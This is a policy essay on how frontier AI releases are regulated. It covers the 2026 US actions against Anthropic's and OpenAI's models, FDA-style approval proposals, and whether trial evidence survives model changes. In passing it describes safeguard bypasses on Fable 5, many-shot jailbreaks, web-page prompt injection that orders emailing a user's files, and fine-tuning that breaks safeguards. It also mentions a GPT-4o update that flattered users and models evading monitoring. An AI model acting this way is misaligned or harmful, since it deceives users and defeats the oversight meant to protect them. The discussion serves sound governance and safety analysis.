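During these tests in 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but CAISI couldn't have kept the product off the market if OpenAI had refused.

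### "Just like an FDA drug"

White House adviser Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared AI models to drugs in May. Speaking on Fox Business, he suggested that models should be proven safe before release, which would go much further than voluntary testing.

Other members of the administration didn't want this. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's comments. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, told the same network that Chinese and other developers would have models with advanced hacking skills within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems rather than constrain American companies. If he was right about the six months, holding back an American model would give defenders only a little more time.

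Officials were drafting a much milder executive order than Hassett's comparison suggested. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before launch, and the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Even so, Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, saying the order "could have been a blocker". Görgen notes that Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump shortly beforehand.

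Görgen argues that the FDA comparison fails here because the FDA can't abandon its approval process when companies find it inconvenient. This slightly overstates the difference, since the FDA's leaders made one trial the default in February without a new law. But they couldn't have dropped the approval requirement, because Congress set it.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The revision cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

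The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides this using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
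2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming in that time. The FDA, by contrast, can impose a clinical hold during its own 30-day wait.

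Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. One reason may be that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to create such a requirement, as a contributor to Just Security, a law and policy site, has argued.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, a week after the order. Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

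The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). That is a serious worry, given Mythos 5's ability to hack. But Lutnick didn't explain what had changed since Tuesday.

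Anthropic later gave its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report before sending the letter.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these tests were fair, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis.

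The company trained a new safeguard that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more people doing ordinary programming. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the letter allowing this, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for these models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

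### Using export law on a chatbot

Lutnick relied on a power that officials more often use against sales of computer chips to China. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He confirmed that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

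This made the power very quick to use, but it isn't clear that the power applies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, while his order covered nearly all foreigners. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it to their home country. But people who use Fable 5 send it questions and get answers without seeing its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

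The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But in a comparable case, the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

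A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model's release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

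OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the three GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before hackers and hostile governments could use the models, and that officials approved customers case by case. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

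OpenAI complained in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the delay kept the best tools from users, businesses, and the people defending computer systems. It went along with the request because it thought this was the quickest route to a general release.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the models went on general release two days later. The White House objected to this description. An official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

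Lutnick had used different language a week earlier, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through the final version with companies on 4 August but planned to show it only to those taking part.

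The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government refused to release the records on 30 October, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September.

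The refusal came with an index of the withheld records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview began, and the last is dated 17 September, so officials were still clearing users well after GPT-5.6 went on general release.

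There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Spies could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to work out where to look for it. Developers could train their models to score misleadingly low on a published test. But neither reason seems to justify withholding the whole framework, including any rules about how long a review takes or how a company can challenge the result. The FDA, for example, protects companies' trade secrets but publishes the standards that drugs have to meet.

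By early December, the White House still did not appear to have published the framework.

In June, officials told CAISI, the US government's AI testing unit, to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In the UK, the AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

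### How this compares with a regulated stage

| | New drug | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test required by law | Clinical trials | None | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | Target date for the FDA's review | None | None | None published |
| Reasons for the decision | FDA lists the problems | A general security concern | None published | Not known |
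| Appeal | Hearing, then the courts | Limited court review | No formal decision to appeal | None published |

The missing deadline matters most to the company. The FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six for a priority drug. That is much slower than anything the government did to Anthropic or OpenAI, but a drug company can plan for it. On 12 June, Anthropic didn't know whether its models would be back in a week or a year. The framework limits the government's early access to 30 days, but the order doesn't require the government to decide by then.

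An appeal would also have been difficult. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law courts normally use to review agencies, so a company has to rely on narrower arguments, such as that officials exceeded their powers. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because the government had officially only made a request. The executive order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

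California's order against Waymo is a fairer comparison for Lutnick's June order, since both were emergency decisions about products already in use. But the DMV's emergency power is subject to a written standard and a prompt hearing, and its order stopped only Waymo's freeway service. Lutnick's order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans.

### Is this licensing?

Many analysts think the government now licenses frontier models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary order was creating a compulsory approval system. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the limits on GPT-5.6 as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case.

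The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the left. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and a secret process makes it hard to tell a security decision from a punishment or a favour to a competitor.

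Kessler's testimony to Congress supports these analysts. A congressman asked him whether the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order. Companies that know this are likely to treat a request as an instruction.

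The White House can fairly say that no law requires a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model. A drug company, by contrast, breaks the law if it sells an unapproved drug, even if the drug turns out to be harmless. A developer that ignores the framework risks a letter like the one sent to Anthropic, but the government would have to decide to send it and might have to defend it in court.

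"De facto licensing" therefore reasonably describes the pressure on developers, but the system is not yet approval regulation. The government has something close to a veto and CAISI runs real tests, but no public rule requires the tests or explains how they affect the decision. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

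Some critics think restricting releases is a mistake even if officials do it well. Risk analysts at RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Anthropic, by contrast, said on the day it lost its models that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to set up a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

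### Acting quickly and judging well

The government showed that it can stop a release quickly. One letter was enough to remove a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and one request was enough to delay another model for 13 days. This weakens the argument that frontier AI moves too fast for any public body to intervene, at least while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

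It is much less clear that officials judged the evidence well. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, then restricted the model three days after launch. If the Amazon report revealed a serious danger, the earlier tests had missed it, but if it revealed only what weaker models could already do, the government cut off a widely used product over a minor flaw.

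A more generous explanation is that officials weren't sure and wanted time to check. That can be sensible when the possible harm is large and the company can switch the product back on later. But a precaution also has drawbacks when the product helps people defend themselves. Mythos 5's partners lost access to it for two weeks or more, while attackers kept whatever tools they already had.

How the restrictions ended doesn't settle the matter either. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline until the new ones were ready. CAISI might explain this differently, but it hasn't published its findings.

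GPT-5.6 is even harder to assess. CAISI may have found a problem that OpenAI then fixed, or it may have found nothing and cleared a model that was ready on 26 June. To tell which, someone outside the government would need to see what CAISI tested, what it found and what result would have kept the model back.

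## Proposals for regulated release stages for frontier AI

Since 2017, writers on AI policy have proposed ways to combine required testing with a veto, which the US government's interventions of 2026 did not do. The proposals differ mainly in when a developer would need approval to proceed.

### From algorithms to chatbots

In "An FDA for Algorithms", Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how dangerous and how hard to understand they were. Most would face only standards or disclosure rules, but the agency would keep the riskiest off the market until their makers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. Tutt had in mind software such as the systems that drive cars. Its makers couldn't always predict or explain what it would do, so he expected the courts to struggle to assign blame after an accident.

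The idea reached a Senate hearing in May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment", as Carpenter and Ezell quote him. Under his proposal, a developer could freely test a model on a few people but would need a safety review before offering it to millions. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability.

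Later that year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote *Safe before sale* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They wanted approval gates at several points in the supply chain. The developer of a model might need permission, and so might a bank that used the model to advise people on loans. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe, and industry fees would help fund the regulator. A gate for the bank makes sense because it decides what the model can do with customers' money, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies like the bank often lack the expertise and inside knowledge of the model needed to test it rigorously.

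The AI Now Institute's 2024 study drew lessons from the FDA but did not propose a design. One lesson came from the FDA's requirement that companies prove a drug works. That requirement is hard to copy because a frontier model has no single use to test, and most later proposals cover only safety. But a regulator that ignores benefits has no good basis for accepting any risk. The FDA approves cancer drugs with severe side effects, for example, because untreated cancer is worse.

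### A gate before training

*Certified Safe* sets out the most detailed design, with one gate before training and another before deployment. The design applies to any model that a developer plans to train with computing power above a high threshold.

1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow and shows that it has taken the agreed safety and security measures.
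2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements for deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions for using it, and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

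One requirement might be that the model can't help a beginner make a nerve agent. The developer could ask some beginners to plan the work with the model and others to plan it with only a search engine, then have chemists compare the plans.

The regulator sets the requirements before anyone knows how well the finished model will perform, which makes it harder to relax them afterwards. The developer's forecasts are useful too. If a half-trained model is already better at hacking than the developer predicted the finished one would be, the regulator learns early that it can't rely on the other forecasts.

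*Certified Safe* supports its choice of model by citing the record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people killed in the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. The paper acknowledges five difficulties with its proposal, including writing a complete set of requirements and designing experiments that reliably test them.

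In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes phasing in similar gates through domestic regulation, the first of four institutions modelled partly on the control of nuclear technology. Developers would begin by telling the government about large training runs and sharing their own test results. Later, they would need approval for each large run, and regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise deployment. If the results were unsatisfactory, regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so poor results needn't end the project. Developers would have a strong reason to cooperate because the government could stop those that refused from acquiring the large stocks of advanced chips they need.

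Both designs use computing power to decide which models need approval, because a regulator can measure it before training starts. Belfield uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which he expects to rise over time. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made scale less important.

This has largely happened. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A regulator using Belfield's threshold would not have examined them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that thresholds based on the scale of training also miss the gains developers were increasingly getting by letting models reason for longer before answering.

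Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give computing power a smaller role. Under their scheme, an independent body would certify which of three tiers an AI system belongs to, based on its capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose. If these factors indicate different tiers, the system would go into the highest. Anyone could download a simple model meant for teaching, while people who wanted a more capable one might have to register. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and they couldn't download the weights.

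Unlike a sequence of trial phases, this proposal would keep a frontier model restricted however well it behaved. It would presumably have kept Claude Fable 5 from the general public permanently.

### A limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people, becomes "relative to people". Developers would agree on a limit and go past it only after showing that they had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

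To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10 every time, its perplexity is 10. If it gives the correct word a probability of 1/5, its perplexity is 5, so a lower score is better. In practice the probabilities vary from word to word, and researchers average their logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N)

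Here p<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gave to the correct first word, and N is the number of words. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers track during pretraining, the first and usually largest part of a model's training.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using perplexity about a week earlier. He wanted each developer to commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought perplexity much better than computing power for this purpose because it reflects gains in efficiency.

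Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers go on to train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Developers could also easily game the measure, and a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

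In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much the first drawback matters, using an index of many capability tests to compare models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (likely range 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov stresses that the result may not hold for the leading companies' models, especially once a cap gave developers a reason to put all their effort into other kinds of improvement.

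Perplexity would work much like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. It is quick to measure and has so far tracked what people care about, but a limit on perplexity would reward developers for building models in which it no longer does.

Even with a better measure, the proposal would have a larger gap, because it doesn't establish who decides whether a developer may go further. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh, since Altman and Brockman accept that a developer should have to show its safeguards before going further. But in 2023 OpenAI's *Governance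 of superintelligence* called for "strong public oversight" of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems. Unless someone outside the companies can refuse permission, the new limits would be a promise the companies make together.

### State laws without a veto

No American state makes developers get approval before releasing a frontier model. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

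From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind in any state. An auditor may well find that a company has ignored its own framework, but the company doesn't need a clean audit to release its next model, and it could release several models between audits.

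Two states nearly adopted a stronger rule. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before signing the act. Under either ban, developers would have judged the risk themselves instead of seeking a regulator's approval, and the state could have sued if it thought they had judged wrongly.

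Disclosure laws may still help regulators prepare to require approval. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators can learn from lighter rules, as they did with drugs between the inspections of 1906 and the approvals of 1938. For instance, regulators could use incident reports to identify which harms would make good endpoints. Learning this way is dangerous because, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the worst harms from AI may be hard to recover from.

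### What Congress might let the government block

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of the most powerful models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed a model without joining would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. To impose the fine, the government would only have to show that the developer had skipped the tests or withheld information. A developer whose model did badly in the tests could still release it, unless Congress later added a power to block releases.

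The main federal bill in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much stronger than a draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Politico published that draft on 16 October.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials would have to convince a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft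 AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The evidence would come largely from independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. They would examine each developer and its models periodically and report any such imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.

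Under these rules, uncertainty would favour release. If the FDA can't tell whether a drug is safe, the drug stays off the market, because the company has to show that it is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous, which is hardest when nobody has tested the model properly. The word "imminent" makes this harder still, since officials may be confident that a model is dangerous without knowing when someone will misuse it. The California DMV's "imminent hazard" test for driverless cars is easier to meet, because the likelihood of one severe injury is enough. Any hearing comes after the DMV's order.

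In June, the government had acted over a flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards without having to meet a high standard. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would probably have failed to persuade a judge that the flaw threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion. That would have been the correct result if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic said, but a bad one if officials knew of a worse danger that they couldn't yet prove.

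Hashim argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. It would also override some state laws. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic said after the criticism that this part of the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Federal bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

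### An illustrative scheme

None of these proposals specifies every part of a stage. The illustrative scheme below combines pieces of the drug, car and AI regimes. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and its numbers are only examples.

Suppose a developer is training a general-purpose model that can write software and carry out tasks on a user's computer. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls.

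| Stage | Exposure cap | Endpoints | Pass mark | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 500 employees for 8 weeks | Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks; attempts to evade monitoring | Test scores below limits set before training ends; no successful evasion | The regulator, using outside evaluators' tests |
| Consented trial | 3,000 volunteers for 12 weeks, half of them using an older model | Serious losses from actions the user didn't authorise; safeguards broken by 200 paid attackers | At most 6 serious losses with the new model; at most 2 attackers succeed | The regulator, advised by an independent monitoring board |
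| Capped release | 1 million accounts for 8 weeks | Confirmed serious incidents; time taken to switch the model off | At most 10 incidents; under an hour in every drill | The regulator, with written reasons |
| General release | No cap on accounts, but no publication of weights | The same incidents, counted every quarter; follow-up studies | At most 1 incident per 100,000 accounts; studies finished on time | The regulator, which can bring back the cap |

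The developer notifies the regulator while the model is still in training. As with a drug's first human trial, employees can start using the model 30 days later unless the regulator orders a hold. This adds little delay, because the 30 days run while training continues.

In the consented trial, volunteers learn about the risks and agree to them, but don't know whether they have the new model or the old one. The trial can measure how often the model deletes the wrong files or emails the wrong person. Volunteers are unlikely to misuse the model as criminals would, so the developer also pays 200 skilled people to attack the safeguards.

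Suppose the new model causes nine serious losses among its 1,500 users. That is over the limit of six, so it fails, even if five of the losses came from a single faulty spreadsheet tool. The regulator could ask for a second trial, or let the developer go on to the capped release with that tool switched off. But suppose the older model, which is already on sale, caused eight losses in the control group. Then the limit looks too strict, because refusing the new model leaves people with one that is about as bad. The regulator and the developer would have done better to agree on a limit relative to the older model.

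The capped release then includes people who didn't volunteer for research and who use the model for ordinary work. The regulator has two weeks to decide at each of the three gates between stages, and its silence doesn't count as approval. The developer can appeal a refusal. After general release, the cap returns automatically if the developer misses the deadline for a follow-up study. The FDA has no such automatic penalty.

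If the model passes everything the first time, the process takes 34 weeks, with 28 for the stages and 6 for the decisions. Anthropic took 15 weeks from giving employees an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public.

### Five premises

A scheme like this depends on frontier models resembling drugs in several respects. Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that have allowed approval regulation to work for medicines. The regulator can identify the product, because each drug is a particular molecule that the company must register before testing it on people. It can also identify the company responsible. Researchers know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established methods for estimating how likely each one is.

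The other conditions concern what the regulator can see. A company can hardly run a clinical trial in secret, since the trial involves hospitals, ethics boards and outside scientists. Selling an unapproved drug widely is hard too, partly because insurers won't normally pay for it. A regulator can also keep track of the companies because there are few enough of them.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, though they think new policies or changes in the industry could bring it closer. In their view, the main obstacles are that regulators may be unable to enforce testing requirements and limits on development, and that researchers lack well-established warning signs of catastrophic harm.

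Their conditions can be turned into four premises about frontier AI. A fifth concerns whether approval is worth its cost.

1. The product stays the same. The regulator approves the model that the 3,000 volunteers used, so the results help the public only if the public gets essentially that model. A pill doesn't change after its trial, but developers can retrain a model, give it new tools or alter its safeguards.

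2. Limited exposure reveals the product's harms. The trial has to be large enough, long enough and realistic enough for the important problems to appear. It also needs endpoints that capture them, which is difficult if the worst harms are rare or if nobody has thought of them.

3. The developer can keep exposure limited. A cap of 1 million accounts means little if users share access or thieves copy the weights. Harm also has to stay roughly in proportion to the number of users, since one person with a dangerous enough model could injure many people who never joined the trial.

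4. A gatekeeper can check the evidence and refuse. Someone outside the company must know that the model exists, understand the tests well enough to notice a misleading result, and have the legal power and independence to say no. The developer also has to be unable to escape the decision by moving abroad, or by using the model only internally.

5. The harm averted exceeds the cost of delay. Even a perfect gate would do more damage than good if models rarely failed it and each delay kept useful tools from doctors, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The answer depends partly on competitors, because holding back one model for 34 weeks prevents little if another company releases an equally dangerous one in the tenth.

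## Whether a model stays the same product after its trial

A drug company needs the FDA's permission to change the molecule in an approved pill, and even to make major changes to how it manufactures the pill. AI developers often change their models, and customers can alter them further, so the first premise, that the product stays the same after its trial, is false for frontier models if taken literally. A regulator could still rely on a trial's results if it could tell which changes left them valid.

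### Five changes to one model

Suppose the model in the illustrative scheme has passed its trial with volunteers and 200 paid attackers, and is on general release. The developer then issues a safety patch because someone has found a way to disguise requests for hacking help. The trial's count of serious losses probably still applies to the patched model, since few volunteers would have made such requests.

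But even a small update can have side effects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days it found that the model was flattering users and endorsing bad decisions, and it later withdrew the update. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users, but the company had not tested specifically for flattery.

Next, the developer lets the model take in 2,000 pages of text at once instead of 200. The trial's results for short tasks still apply, but they don't show whether the model would follow an instruction from page 3 when it reached page 1,900. The change also lets attackers use longer prompts. In 2024, Anthropic found that a prompt with hundreds of invented examples of an AI answering harmful questions could defeat safeguards that withstood a few examples.

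Connecting the model to the web doesn't change its weights, but it probably undermines the trial evidence more than the patch did. The 200 attackers were all users typing requests. A model that reads web pages can also encounter instructions that a stranger has hidden there, such as an order to email the user's files to someone else, and nobody in the trial tested for this.

A bank then fine-tunes the model, training it further on the bank's own letters so that it matches their style. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, broke its safeguards. Harmless training data also weakened them, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much older model, but the bank still has a version that no volunteer used in the trial. The trial's results now apply mainly to any separate filters that the developer runs around the model.

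Finally, the developer may replace the base model, the one produced by pretraining, and keep the product's name. Almost none of the old trial results apply to the new model, but they are still useful for comparison because the old model can serve as the control in the new one's trial.

The amount of engineering behind a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs a new trial. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, similarly concludes that the type of technical change can't settle the matter by itself. One company in the Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for medical AI, makes software that sorts skin lesions by how urgently they need attention. If a clinic stopped having a clinician confirm each result, the software would be the same but the risk to patients could be much higher.

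### Approving a version or a use

A regulator could approve one exact version of a model and treat any other version as a new product. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar way of tracking versions in hospitals in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*. Any change to a model, its prompt or its knowledge base would create a new version, and staff would identify everything that depends on it before release. They also want separate evidence for combinations of tools, because two tools that each passed their tests can fail together if, for example, they were built for different groups of patients. The same could happen when someone combines a tested model with other software to build an agent.

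This keeps the product closest to the version that was tested, but a developer that found a security hole would have to leave it open while waiting for approval. It also causes trouble for a company that builds its product on someone else's model, since the supplier can update that model without asking. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, perhaps through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

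Regulators could also approve the conditions of use and let the developer change the software. California largely does this for driverless cars, since its seven triggers for an amended application don't include ordinary software updates. Medical regulators rely on a device's "intended purpose", which is what its maker says it is for.

The AI Airlock showed that generative AI can easily stray from that job even when nobody changes the product. One of the seven products in its second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, was TORTUS, a tool that listens to medical consultations and writes notes. TORTUS was supposed to document what people said without influencing the diagnosis. About 39% of real-world notes showed signs of going beyond that purpose without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them.

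Advance testing made one of TORTUS's two guardrails look more useful than it was. That guardrail was meant to stop people from manipulating the tool. It worked well in simulations but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate anything. The other guardrail removed invented content and worked in both settings, so it presumably accounted for much of the improvement. These results come from one company's own case study, and other products may stray much less or much more.

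The conditions of use can also change while the software stays the same. TORTUS achieved a precision score of 0.989 in real use, and participants in the MHRA's workshops noted that people may check a reliable tool less carefully over time. If a trial included careful human review, its results may overstate how well the tool will perform in a clinic where staff have got used to clicking "accept".

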